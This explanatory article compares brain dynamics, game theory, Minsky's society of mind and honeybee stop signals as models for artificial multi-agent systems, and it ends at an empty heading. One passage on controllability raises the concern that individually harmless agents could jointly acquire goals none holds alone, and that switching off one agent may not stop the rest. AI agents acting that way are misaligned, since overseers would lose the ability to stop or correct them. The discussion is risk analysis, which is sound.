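# Brain-like cooperation and competition in artificial multi-agent systems, and the limits of the analogy

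## What it means to model artificial agents on a brain or a society

In an artificial multi-agent system, several programs act in the same environment or work on the same task. Some researchers model these systems, and sometimes the inner parts of a single program, on a brain or a society. Brain regions reinforce and suppress one another, and members of a society trade and divide up work. Neuroscientists and economists both describe such interactions as cooperation or competition, but they mean different things by those words.

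A neuroscientist may call two brain regions competitors if activity in each lowers activity in the other. An economist will call two traders competitors if they both want the same lot at an auction, which only one of them can have. Brain regions don't want anything, so the neuroscientist's term describes only how activity in one region affects activity in the other. Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*. They call an interaction between two regions "cooperative" if more activity in one raises activity in the other, and "competitive" if it lowers it.

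In neural competition, more activity in one unit lowers activity in another, whether or not either has interests. Strategic competition occurs when agents pursue goals that cannot all be met. Either can occur without the other. Bidders at an auction have conflicting goals, but each bid tends to provoke a higher one, so the rivals increase each other's activity. In an orderly meeting, one colleague falls silent while another speaks, though both want the meeting to go well. Cooperation can likewise mean either activity that reinforces other activity or work towards a shared goal. A designer who reads that competition between regions helps a brain to function, and then gives a group of programs clashing goals, is testing a different mechanism from the one in the brain study.

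### Modules, agents and payoffs

A module is a part that does one job within a larger system, such as the spell-checker in a word processor, and it need not have goals of its own. An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. A subagent is an agent that shares one body or one output with other agents, as when separate controllers for hunger and thirst steer the same robot.

The line between a module and an agent is unclear. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) note in the introduction to *Multiagent Systems* that there is no definitive answer even to what a single agent is. They loosely define a multi-agent system as several autonomous entities with different information or interests, so a team whose members all want the same thing still counts if they know different things. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent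 Systems?*, point out that some formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents, and they argue that talk of beliefs and plans can hide what a program computes. Calling a thermostat an agent does not help explain what turns it on and off, so their objection is stronger for small parts like this than for a program that tries another way to reach the same goal when its first attempt fails.

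When the parts do have goals, their situations can be studied with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory sorts these situations by their payoffs, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each player. In each table below, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first. The examples are from Shoham and Leyton-Brown.

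In a common-payoff game every player receives the same payoff whatever happens. Two drivers approach each other in a country with no traffic rules:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on can crash even though neither gains from the other's loss, because the payoffs are the same whether both keep left or both keep right. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how programs learn from reward, describes another difficulty, called the credit assignment problem. When a whole team receives one reward, it is hard to work out which member earned it.

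In a zero-sum game the two payoffs always add up to zero. Two players each show a coin. If the faces match, the row player takes both coins, and if they differ the column player does:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly clash. Suppose two people share a network. Correct software slows down when the network is congested, and defective software does not. The payoffs are delays in milliseconds, with a minus sign because delay is bad:

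| | Correct | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Defective software cuts a player's delay from 1 to 0 if the other player runs correct software, and from 4 to 3 if the other player runs defective software. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better with the defective version whatever the other does, and both end up with a delay of 3 when they could have had 1.

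Pure conflict is uncommon. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers the simplest games, with two players and two choices each. If only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 such games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually removes pure conflict, since two of the three can gain by siding against the other. Machine-learning research has nevertheless leaned towards pure conflict, in chess, Go and two-player poker. From a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues estimated that about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to research on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

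None of the three tables applies directly to brain regions, because regions have no payoffs. If we assigned them payoffs, the natural choice would be the welfare of the whole animal, which all its regions share (setting aside conflicts of interest between the cells of a body). Two regions that suppress each other would then belong with the drivers, at the opposite end of the scale from the coin players.

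### Wiring, dynamics and function

A designer can model artificial agents on a brain by copying its wiring (which parts connect to which), its dynamics (how activity in those parts changes over time), or its function (what the arrangement achieves for the animal). Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Knowing which brain regions are connected is not enough to tell how they affect each other's activity. The main methods for tracing fibres between regions show whether a connection exists and how strong it is, but they give every connection a positive sign. Luppi and colleagues note that most whole-brain models have therefore assumed that connected regions raise each other's activity. Researchers also cannot infer the wiring from the activity. When activity in one region lowers activity in another, the cause may be a long inhibitory fibre, an excitatory fibre that ends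 on a local inhibitory circuit, a delay in conduction, or a property of the blood flow that brain scanners measure. For this reason, Luppi and colleagues refuse to equate competition between regions with inhibition between neurons.

The step from wiring to function is no safer. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built two small networks of 100 artificial neurons each, with dense connections inside each network and a variable number between them. Each network received an image of one handwritten digit. The pair had to report the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. In principle each network could read its own digit and pass the other a single bit of information, odd or even. If *p* is the fraction of the possible cross-connections that exist, a standard measure of how modular the wiring is comes to

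*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*),

which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, up to almost ½. Béna and Goodman then measured in three ways how far each network had specialised in its own digit. On two of the measures specialisation began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 cross-connections out of a possible 10,000 in each direction. On the third it rose earlier, but not by much until *Q* reached about 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, where the wiring still looks clearly modular, there was little or no specialisation on any of them. These were tiny networks with one artificial task, so the thresholds say nothing about where a brain would fall. But a single clear counterexample is enough to block the inference from separate wiring to separate jobs.

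Systems with different dynamics can also perform the same function, as a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, shows. *Cross-Exclusion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes an animal that is both very hungry and very thirsty. Suppose its most urgent need always takes control, as if needs bid in a central marketplace. The animal walks to the northern plain for food, takes one bite, and is now more thirsty than hungry. It walks to the southern lake, takes one sip, and is more hungry than thirsty again. It exhausts itself walking back and forth. One remedy is to hold the bidding less often, though the animal then reacts slowly to emergencies. Another is mutual inhibition, which Minsky calls cross-exclusion. Each need's controller suppresses the others, so a small lead grows until only one controller is active. Both remedies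 stop the constant switching. The same dynamics can also serve different functions. Minsky adds that a group of mutually inhibiting units can serve as a short-term memory, because it stays in whatever state the last strong signal left it.

### Minsky's mindless agents and the modular robot

The idea of a mind as a society grew out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures of children's blocks. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), they found that no single method was enough even for this task. For instance, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. By 1977, in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*,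 Minsky was describing the mind as an organised society of very simple "agents" that communicate with one another.

Minsky's 1986 book builds a mind from little parts, "each mindless by itself" (*Prologue*). The main example, in the section *The World of Blocks*, is a part named Builder, which makes towers with the help of simpler parts that find, grasp and move blocks. Builder seems from the outside to know how to build, but inside it are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky's rule is that whenever an agent seems to need intelligence to do its work, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler agents, because otherwise the intelligence is still unexplained. His "agents" are therefore modules in the present-day sense, and the competition between hunger and thirst is neural competition, even though it is described as bidding.

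Minsky saw that the book's title might mislead. Its *Glossary and Bibliography* keeps the word "community" for groups of people, so as not to suggest that "a human mind resembles a human community in any particular way". Singh gives a reason for the caution: people are general-purpose, while the agents of the theory are narrow specialists. Yet the book still describes these agents in social terms. One of its principles, reproduced in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, is that a long conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens that agent's "status" among its competitors, until others take over and the conflicting parts are "dismissed". The caution matters more now than in 1986, because language-model agents can each attempt almost any task, which makes a team of them closer to a human community than to the society in the book. Minsky also admits that nobody had yet simulated the book's theories,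 partly because they were not specified clearly enough, and Singh found few attempts to implement much of them in the years that followed.

At the start of the 2000s, Joanna Bryson and Lynn Andrea Stein made a more definite comparison, between brains and the programs that control mobile robots and virtual characters. Their paper *Modularity and Specialized Learning* observes that designers of such programs had converged on three components. Skill modules each combine the perception and movements for one task. An action-selection system decides which skills run and in what order. An alarm system works in parallel and can redirect attention when something urgent happens. The paper matches the skills roughly to specialised areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It matches action selection to the basal ganglia, deep structures whose outputs inhibit the centres that control movement, and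 the alarm to the amygdala, which triggers emotional responses to danger. Bryson and Stein argue that animals and robots face similar problems, so an organisation that robots need is likely to exist in animals too.

This comparison is between functions, and Bryson and Stein acknowledge that it fits loosely. A robot's grasping skill covers everything from camera to hand. In a mammal, grasping uses the retinas, visual cortex, several other cortical areas and feedback from the limb, and most of these also serve many other acts. Engineers keep modules simple and separate so that people can build them, whereas evolution adds new uses to any structure that suits them. Bryson and Stein also warn that a solution found in nature is not necessarily the best one.

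### Adaptability and controllability

The main hope for many-part designs is that they will adapt well and quickly when their task or surroundings change. If different parts do different jobs, the argument goes, a designer or a learning process can change one without changing the rest. Bryson and Stein distinguish learning within a skill, learning to use existing skills in a new order, and learning an entirely new skill, which was beyond the machine learning of their time. Suppression can also help by keeping an unsuitable part quiet without erasing it, so that the part is still there when conditions change back. When the parts are whole agents rather than modules, the hope is that several will try different approaches to a problem and the group will shift its effort to whichever works.

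The main worry is controllability, which here means how far people can predict, correct and stop a system. Control engineers use the word more narrowly, for whether inputs can steer a system into any chosen state. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fear that agents that are harmless individually could together acquire abilities or goals that none of them has alone, and that errors tolerable in a single agent could compound as they spread through a network. If so, testing each agent separately will miss these problems, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out about current safety testing. A fault is also harder to correct when no single part contains it, and switching off one agent may not stop the others from continuing the job. Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* already includes this difficulty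 in its definition of an agent, as a part simple enough to understand by itself, even though groups of such parts may behave in ways that are much harder to understand.

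## How brain regions reinforce and suppress one another

Maps of the brain's wiring don't show which regions raise each other's activity and which lower it. Luppi and colleagues tried to infer this by simulation. They built a model of each brain from its wiring, ran it, and compared its activity with a scan of the real brain. They then repeatedly adjusted the strengths of the connections and reran the model until the match stopped improving. They did this with two versions of the model for each brain, one in which every connection had to stay positive and one in which connections could turn negative.

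The recordings were functional MRI scans of 100 people, 10 macaque monkeys (19 scans in all) and 10 mice, all at rest. Functional MRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. The human wiring maps came from scans that estimate the course of nerve fibres from the way water moves along them. The mouse map came from a more reliable method, in which researchers inject a substance that travels along the fibres and see where it ends up. The macaque map combined both methods. Each person had their own wiring map, while all the macaques shared one map and all the mice shared another.

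### Oscillators joined by weighted connections

Each region in the model is an oscillator, a unit whose activity tends to rise and fall at its own rhythm. Two numbers, *x* and *y*, describe its state. Luppi and colleagues give these equations for how fast the two numbers change in region *n*:

d*x*ₙ/d*t* = (*a*ₙ − *x*ₙ² − *y*ₙ²) *x*ₙ − *ω*ₙ*y*ₙ + Σₚ *G*ₙₚ (*x*ₚ − *x*ₙ) + *βη*ₙ(*t*)

d*y*ₙ/d*t* = (*a*ₙ − *x*ₙ² − *y*ₙ²) *y*ₙ + *ω*ₙ*x*ₙ + Σₚ *G*ₙₚ (*y*ₚ − *y*ₙ) + *βη*ₙ(*t*)

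The symbols have these meanings:

- *x*ₙ stands for the signal that a scanner would record from region *n*, and *y*ₙ is a companion variable. As the pair circles around zero, *x*ₙ rises and falls. *t* is time.
- *a*ₙ sets whether the region keeps a rhythm going by itself. Above zero it does, and below zero its activity dies away. The value here is −0.02, just below the threshold, so a small disturbance makes the region swing for a while before it settles.
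- The squared terms stop the activity from growing without limit.
- *ω*ₙ sets the speed of the region's own rhythm, which comes from the scans. The frequency is *ω*ₙ/2π.
- *G*ₙₚ is the weight of the connection from region *p* to region *n*, and Σₚ adds up the contributions of all the regions.
- *η*ₙ(*t*) is random noise, and *β*, set to 0.01, is its size.

The sign of a connection's weight determines whether two regions cooperate or compete. Suppose *x*ₚ is 0.03, *x*ₙ is 0.01 and the weight is 0.05. The connection adds 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.001 to the rate of change of *x*ₙ, which pushes *x*ₙ towards *x*ₚ. If the weight is −0.05, the connection subtracts 0.001 and pushes *x*ₙ away from *x*ₚ.

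Because these signals swing above and below zero, a negative connection from region *p* to region *n* pushes *n* down when *p* is high and up when *p* is low. The two regions therefore tend to alternate. In Minsky's cross-exclusion, by contrast, one controller stays active and keeps the others inactive.

The weights start at the strengths in the wiring map. After each run, the researchers calculate the functional connectivity (*FC*), which is the correlation over time between the activity of each pair of regions. They then change every weight slightly:

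new *G*ₙₚ = old *G*ₙₚ + *ε* (*FC* in scan − *FC* in model) + *ε*′ (lagged *FC* in scan − lagged *FC* in model)

Lagged *FC* is the correlation between one region's activity now and another's a moment later. The step sizes are *ε* = 0.0002 and *ε*′ = 0.00004. (The published formula omits *ε*′ and repeats one of the lagged terms, apparently by mistake. The version here follows the accompanying text.) If two regions have a correlation of −0.2 in the scan and +0.1 in the model, the first correction lowers the weight between them by 0.0002 × 0.3 = 0.00006. After many rounds the weight may reach zero, which is the minimum in the cooperative-only model, but the other model allows it to become negative. Neither model can create a connection that is missing from the wiring map.

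### How much negative connections improve the match

Every individual's model had negative weights. In the table, fit is the correlation between functional connectivity in the scans and in the simulation, so a perfect match would be 1. Group fit compares averages over all individuals of a species.

| | Human | Macaque | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 100 | 19 | 10 |
| Regions in the model | 100 | 82 | 72 |
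| Negative connections | 25% | 38% | 28% |
| Group fit, cooperative only | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Group fit, negative weights allowed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Mean individual fit, cooperative only | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mean individual fit, negative weights allowed | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

These are large improvements. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, and by that measure the human group fit rose from 18 to 76 per cent.

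Some improvement was to be expected. A model with only positive weights is a special case of a model with weights of either sign, so allowing negative weights could not worsen the best possible fit. Negative weights also help reproduce the many negative correlations in the scans. To test whether this fully explained the improvement, Luppi and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which is never negative and measures how much knowing one region's activity reduces uncertainty about another's. The model with negative weights matched this measure better too.

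Negative connections tend to be weaker than positive ones and to join regions that are further apart. Positive connections form tight clusters of neighbouring regions, while negative ones are spread more thinly across the brain. The negative connections still matter to the models' fit, which fell quickly when the researchers deleted negative weights from the finished models. Negative connections also join regions with opposite biological profiles more often than chance would predict. For instance, where one region has many receptors of a certain type, the other tends to have few.

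Luppi and colleagues take this as a sign that the negative weights reflect real biology, and point out that regions with opposite receptors are likely to respond in opposite ways to the same signal. But if a chemical signal from elsewhere in the brain excites one region and quietens another, their activity will move in opposite directions even if neither affects the other. The equations include only noise for each region and connections between regions, so the fitting procedure would probably have to represent a shared signal as a negative connection.

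### Synchrony, metastability and synergy

A model with only positive connections synchronises too much. Luppi and colleagues found that such a model often came close to total synchrony, and they describe a vicious cycle in which regions keep raising each other's activity. This can happen because, in the model's equations, a positive connection shrinks the difference between two regions. Once they are in step, *x*ₚ − *x*ₙ is zero and the connection has no effect, so only noise and the regions' slightly different rhythms can separate them again. A negative connection makes a small difference larger, which stops the whole network from settling into one shared rhythm.

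To measure synchrony, the researchers find each region's phase *φ*, its position in its current cycle, and calculate

*R*(*t*) = | Σₖ e^(i*φ*ₖ(*t*)) | / *N*

for all *N* regions. The formula treats each phase as the hand of a clock and averages the hands. If they all point the same way, *R* is 1, and if they point evenly in all directions, *R* is 0. Metastability, as this study measures it, is the standard deviation of *R* over time. It is high when a brain keeps switching between more and less synchrony, and low when synchrony hardly changes.

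Metastability can be too high. It was higher in the cooperative-only model than in real brains, because the model swung in and out of extreme synchrony. Negative connections brought it down towards the real values. When Luppi and colleagues randomly rewired the connections but kept the number at each region the same, negative weights improved metastability just as much. The benefit therefore depends little on the brain's exact wiring, and we can learn little from it about how brains in particular are organised.

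Synergy is information about a system's future that is available only when its parts are considered together. Suppose two lamps switch on and off at random, and a bell rings a moment later if exactly one of them is on. Someone who sees only one lamp has no clue whether the bell will ring, but someone who sees both knows for certain. For two brain regions X and Y, the information that their past holds about their joint future divides into four parts:

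total = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either region alone, and unique information from only one of them. There are several ways to separate these parts, and the amount of synergy depends on the method. Luppi and colleagues paired each region's past with each region's future and counted the smallest amount of information in any of the four pairings as redundant. They reported only the synergy that persists from past to future.

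Two regions have no synergy if they are unrelated or if they carry exactly the same information. In the cooperative-only model, the regions carry too much of the same information. Negative connections let the regions differ more while still affecting one another. Adding them raised synergy in all three species, though not to the level found in real brains. Researchers have since applied the same idea to teams of language-model agents.

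The fitting procedure tuned the weights only to match functional connectivity, so these changes were a by-product. Luppi and colleagues also compared each moment of activity in the simulated human brains with 123 maps of the regions involved in functions such as attention and movement, drawn from more than 14,000 published imaging studies. The average correlation with the best-matching map rose from 0.29 to 0.35, which was also a by-product. These results are harder to explain away than the fit itself, because the weights were not tuned to produce them.

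### Whether extra freedom explains the fit

A model with enough adjustable weights can fit almost anything, including the random noise in a single scan. Each human model has roughly 1,000 or more, so Luppi and colleagues ran many checks on whether the negative weights had merely made it easier for the models to fit noise.

Weights between −0.1 and 0.1 have twice the range of weights between 0 and 0.1, which could have explained the better fit of the model with negative weights. The researchers therefore doubled the cooperative-only model's upper limit to 0.2, and it still fitted much worse. They also gave it a wiring map with at least twice as many connections, and the model with negative weights still fitted better in every comparison. In humans, the cooperative-only model had about 65 per cent of possible connections, against 20 to 25 per cent for the model with negative weights. The figures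 were about 55 against 25 per cent in the macaque, and the researchers tried both 50 against 25 and 100 against 50 per cent in the mouse.

The researchers also fitted the model to the first half of each scan and compared the result with the second half, and the two still matched well. When they fitted a separate model to each half, the two sets of weights had a mean correlation of more than 0.80 in humans and mice and more than 0.75 in macaques. Both halves came from the same session, so these tests rule out fitting to passing noise but not to anything that lasted through the whole scan. The models with negative weights were also better at telling individuals apart. When the researchers compared a human model with another person's scan, its fit dropped by an average of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the cooperative-only model.

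The most direct check tested whether the procedure finds negative connections that are not there. Luppi and colleagues simulated activity from a model with only positive weights. About 30 per cent of the correlations in that activity were negative, but when they fitted the flexible model to it, all the weights came out positive. In a second test, they started from models with known weights of both signs, and for most individuals the recovered weights correlated with the true ones at about 0.85 or more.

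Together these checks make simple overfitting an unlikely explanation, but they cannot show that the model is right. The artificial data in the last two tests came from the same equations that the procedure then fitted, so no outside signal acted on two regions at once. A real brain may well have such signals, and no test on data from these equations can show how the procedure would handle them.

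### The memory test and the claim about intelligent systems

Luppi and colleagues tested whether competition helps a brain to do anything, since a better match with brain scans does not show this. They used the fitted weights as the wiring of an artificial neural network and gave it a memory task. In this method, called reservoir computing, a signal enters the network and echoes around it. The network's connections stay fixed while a simple readout learns to extract useful information from the echoes.

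The network had one node for each brain region. Random numbers between −1 and 1 entered through nodes in the visual regions, and the readout took its data from the regions for movement and touch. At each step the network updated its activity **x** by the rule

**x**(*t* + 1) = tanh(**W**ᵢₙ *u*(*t* + 1) + **W x**(*t*))

where *u* is the input, **W**ᵢₙ feeds it to the visual nodes, **W** holds the fitted weights, and tanh is a function that keeps every value between −1 and 1. The readout then had to reproduce the input from one step ago, from two steps ago, and so on up to 20. For each delay the researchers took the correlation between the readout's answer and the right answer, ignoring its sign, and they added up the 20 results. The highest possible score was therefore 20. They tried 16 overall strengths for each network's connections and kept its best score, so that neither type of network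 lost out through a poor setting.

| | Cooperative only | Negative weights allowed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.27 | 4.35 | 1.9% |
| Macaque | 4.31 | 4.63 | 7.4% |
| Mouse | 4.15 | 4.45 | 7.2% |

All the networks scored about as well as one that recalled the last four inputs perfectly and nothing before them. The human gain of 0.08 is much smaller than the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 0.19 for the cooperative networks and 0.33 for those with negative weights. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human network with negative weights would beat a randomly chosen cooperative one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for macaques and 93 per cent for mice. No difference would give 50 per cent. The macaque result also rests on less evidence than it seems, because the statistical test counted 19 scans from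 10 animals as 19 separate cases. An earlier version of the study, *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* (Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues, 2024), had similar gains of 1.6, 8.4 and 8.2 per cent.

Luppi and colleagues repeated the memory test with cooperative-only networks that had about twice as many connections as the networks with negative weights. The networks with negative weights still did better in humans and mice, but the denser cooperative network did better in macaques. At least for this task, then, extra positive connections can sometimes make up for the lack of negative ones. Even so, the macaque model with negative weights matched the brain scans better than the cooperative one.

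A University of Oxford news item suggests a much broader conclusion, that the findings may reflect "fundamental principles of how intelligent systems work", because they hold across species and because networks with competition did better on the memory task.

Agreement between humans, macaques and mice is weak evidence for a general principle of intelligent systems, because all three are mammals and inherited much of their brain organisation from a common ancestor. Luppi and colleagues suggest that evolution may have conserved the biology behind the competitive connections. Stronger evidence would have to come from systems without that ancestry, such as octopuses or artificial networks that develop the same organisation during training. The species whose models gained most in realism also did not gain most in memory. Negative weights more than doubled the human group fit but raised the human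 memory score by less than 2 per cent.

The memory test is also limited as evidence about AI because it compares networks that have negative weights with networks that have none. Ordinary artificial neural networks already have both positive and negative weights, since training can push any weight above or below zero and engineers rarely forbid negative values. Allowing negative weights is therefore an advance for whole-brain models but not for most AI systems.

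The gain may also have a fairly simple mathematical cause. In a network with only positive weights, the longest-lasting pattern of activity has all the nodes rising and falling together. The researchers scaled each network by the strength of its longest-lasting pattern, so if that pattern is much stronger than the rest, the others die out quickly and much of the detail about past inputs is lost. Negative weights weaken the shared pattern, which lets the others last longer. If this is right, many networks with mixed signs would gain in the same way, whether or not they resembled a brain. The layout of the connections also seems to matter, since scores were generally lower when Luppi and colleagues started from wiring maps with randomly placed connections.

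Luppi and colleagues also cite evidence for taking the test seriously. In a study of several hundred people, memory scores from simulated networks based on each person's brain wiring were related to that person's actual performance on memory and other mental tasks. They also cite evidence that synergy helps artificial networks learn flexibly. But they warn that there are countless kinds of computation, and that the one they tested is more abstract than anything a living brain does during a task. The test shows that the signs of the connections affect how much of a recent signal a fixed network retains. It does not measure adaptability, because the task never changes and the network does not learn. And since the nodes have no goals, the result does not support the idea that rivalry between AI agents would make them work better.

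### What a negative connection could be in the brain

Luppi and colleagues warn that a negative weight does not necessarily represent a nerve fibre that inhibits its target. They think the more likely cause may be an excitatory fibre that ends on a local inhibitory circuit. *Overlooked weak structural connections support human cognition under nonlinear connectome scaling* (2025) raises the same possibility for weak long-distance connections, which mainly carry excitatory signals but can activate both inhibitory and excitatory neurons at the far end.

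Luppi and colleagues strengthened this warning between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, they said that the model allowed claims about the causal role of competitive interactions, and that a negative weight had a definite mechanistic meaning. In the published article, they dropped the causal claim and the word "mechanistic", and added that negative weights could arise without any inhibition between neurons.

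The 2025 preprint *Bridging local and global dynamics* works out in detail how excitation alone could produce the seesaw pattern. It uses a laminar neural mass model, which represents the average activity of large groups of neurons in different layers of the cortex. *Emergence of multifrequency activity in a laminar neural mass model* (de Palma Aristides, Clusella and colleagues, 2026) studies the same type of model and shows that interactions between the layers can produce slow and fast rhythms at the same time, in regular or chaotic patterns.

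In the 2025 version, each brain region contains two groups of excitatory neurons. P1 has a slow rhythm in the alpha band (around 10 cycles a second), and P2 has a fast one in the gamma band (several tens of cycles a second). All the long-range connections are excitatory, but their effect depends on which groups they join. A connection from P1 to P1, or from P2 to P2, makes the slow rhythms of the two regions grow and shrink together, along with their simulated scanner signals. A connection from P1 in one region to P2 in another excites the receiving region's fast group. Because the two rhythms inside that region affect each other, its slow rhythm weakens as the sender's strengthens. A scanner would then record a negative correlation between the regions, even though no inhibitory fibre connects them.

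*Bridging local and global dynamics* tested this mechanism in brain models of 60 people. It estimated from each person's scan which pairs of regions had positive links and which had negative ones, then connected like groups of neurons for the positive links and unlike groups for the negative links. These models matched the scans better than cooperative-only models did. The result shows that excitatory connections can produce the observed pattern, but not that real fibres run from P1 to P2 wherever the model needs them, because the scans determined where the model's connections went. Checking for such fibres would take anatomical data on which layers they start and end in.

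The two studies also differ on how much the wiring map matters. In *Bridging local and global dynamics*, models whose connections came from the scans alone did better than models restricted by anatomy, and the preprint concludes that scans are enough to work out an individual's connections. Luppi and colleagues found that their model fitted less well when they put the anatomical connections in random places. These results are compatible, since a wrong map can worsen a model's fit even if a model with no map does well. But if scans alone are enough, a model can reproduce a brain's pattern of cooperation and competition without having the brain's wiring, so a good match is weak evidence about which connections an engineer should copy.

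## Choosing by mutual inhibition in neurons, bee swarms and artificial networks

Mutual inhibition does not always leave a single winner, as it does in Minsky's cross-exclusion. Two units are enough to show when it does.

### A circuit of two units

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the activity of two units, and *I*₁ and *I*₂ the inputs that drive them. Each unit's activity moves towards its own input minus *w* times the other unit's activity, and never falls below zero:

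d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + max(0, *I*₁ − *w x*₂)

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + max(0, *I*₂ − *w x*₁)

The number *w* is the strength of the inhibition. The floor is zero because a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.8, and *w* is 0.5. The circuit settles at activities of 0.8 and 0.4, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Inhibition has increased the difference between the units from 0.2 in their inputs to 0.4 in their activities, but both stay active, and they settle at these levels whatever their starting activities.

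With *w* = 1.5 and both units starting from zero, unit 1 gains a lead, pushes unit 2 down to zero and settles at 1, an outcome called winner-take-all. But if unit 2 is already active at 0.8 when unit 1's input arrives, unit 2 subtracts 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 from unit 1's input of 1. Unit 1 then never becomes active, even though its input is the larger.

The dividing line is at *w* = 1. As long as each unit's input exceeds the inhibition it receives, subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of unit 1's lead, *D* = *x*₁ − *x*₂:

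d*D*/d*t* = (*I*₁ − *I*₂) − (1 − *w*) *D*

If *w* is below 1, part of any lead leaks away and *D* settles at a fixed value, whereas if *w* is above 1, a lead adds to its own growth. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) gives the same boundary for simple models of neural populations, which have a single stable state as long as the mutual inhibition is weaker than the leak.

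When *w* = 1, the last term disappears and *D* adds up the difference between the inputs over time. If the inputs are noisy, this is the drift-diffusion model, as *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) shows for a version of the circuit without the floor. For a choice between two options, this model takes the least time for any given error rate, so the best inhibition for weighing noisy evidence balances the leak.

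Strong inhibition also makes a winner hard to replace. If *w* is again 1.5 and unit 1 is active at 1, it subtracts 1.5 from its rival's input, so the rival stays silent until that input exceeds 1.5. Once the rival takes over, its input has to fall below about 0.67 before unit 1 can become active again. Between 0.67 and 1.5, the winner is whichever unit was already active, a dependence on the past known as hysteresis.

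The margin stops Minsky's animal from dithering. If a bite of food lowers its hunger from 1 to 0.9, a thirst of 0.95 no longer takes control. But the animal would also keep eating if a predator raised the input for flight to 1.4. In this circuit the same number sets both decisiveness and resistance to change, so a designer cannot increase one without increasing the other. This is a good reason to handle emergencies outside the competition, as the alarm system described by Bryson and Stein does.

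Lock-in can occur without mutual inhibition, and mutual inhibition may sometimes undo it. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) modelled a single population that got stuck in its choice even though it had no rival to inhibit it. The paper suggests that a competing population could break the deadlock by inhibiting the stuck one. Similarly, in the two-unit circuit, a rival that passes the margin completely silences the unit that had been winning.

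Brains do not always settle on one goal through a winner-take-all contest. *How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) examined neurons that represent the direction in which a fruit fly wants to go. The researchers gave models of this circuit two competing goals, started the activity near one goal or the other, and measured how far apart the results were. In a winner-take-all circuit, the result should depend on where the activity started, and a control circuit built to work this way gave results 114 degrees apart. The study concluded that the fly's circuit works by normalisation, which scales each neuron's activity by the activity of the group, and not by selecting a winner.

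### Stop signals in a honeybee swarm

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while a few hundred scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to visit the site. Sometimes another bee gives the dancer a stop signal by butting its head against her and vibrating for about a fifth of a second. Dancers seldom react at once, but the more signals a dancer receives, the more likely she is to stop dancing.

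In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) examined which scouts send stop signals to which dancers. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and offered each two identical boxes. They marked scouts from one box pink and scouts from the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own, a far greater imbalance than the numbers of marked scouts could explain.

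Two more observations support the idea that stop signals suppress a rival site. During the choice, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals when the swarm had one box to consider, compared with 66 per cent when it had two. Once a swarm had chosen, the bias vanished and scouts signalled to dancers of both colours roughly in proportion to their numbers, which probably helps to gather the bees for the flight.

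The evidence that the signals end dances is their timing. In recordings of 109 dances on three other swarms, the signals clustered near the end of each dance, even when the dance was long. If dancers simply attracted more signals the longer they danced, long dances would have drawn many signals by the middle. The inference is reasonable, but an experiment that blocked or imitated the signals would be a stronger test.

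The scouts in these experiments compete only in the neuroscientist's sense. The whole swarm has to move into one cavity, so a scout gains nothing if its own site beats a better one. Like the two drivers choosing a side of the road, all the bees lose if they fail to agree, because a divided swarm may never take off or may struggle to stay together in flight. Stop signals are thus an example of the kind of competition found among neurons, but in a society of animals that can each fly, navigate and inspect a cavity.

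### Where the bee and neuron equations differ

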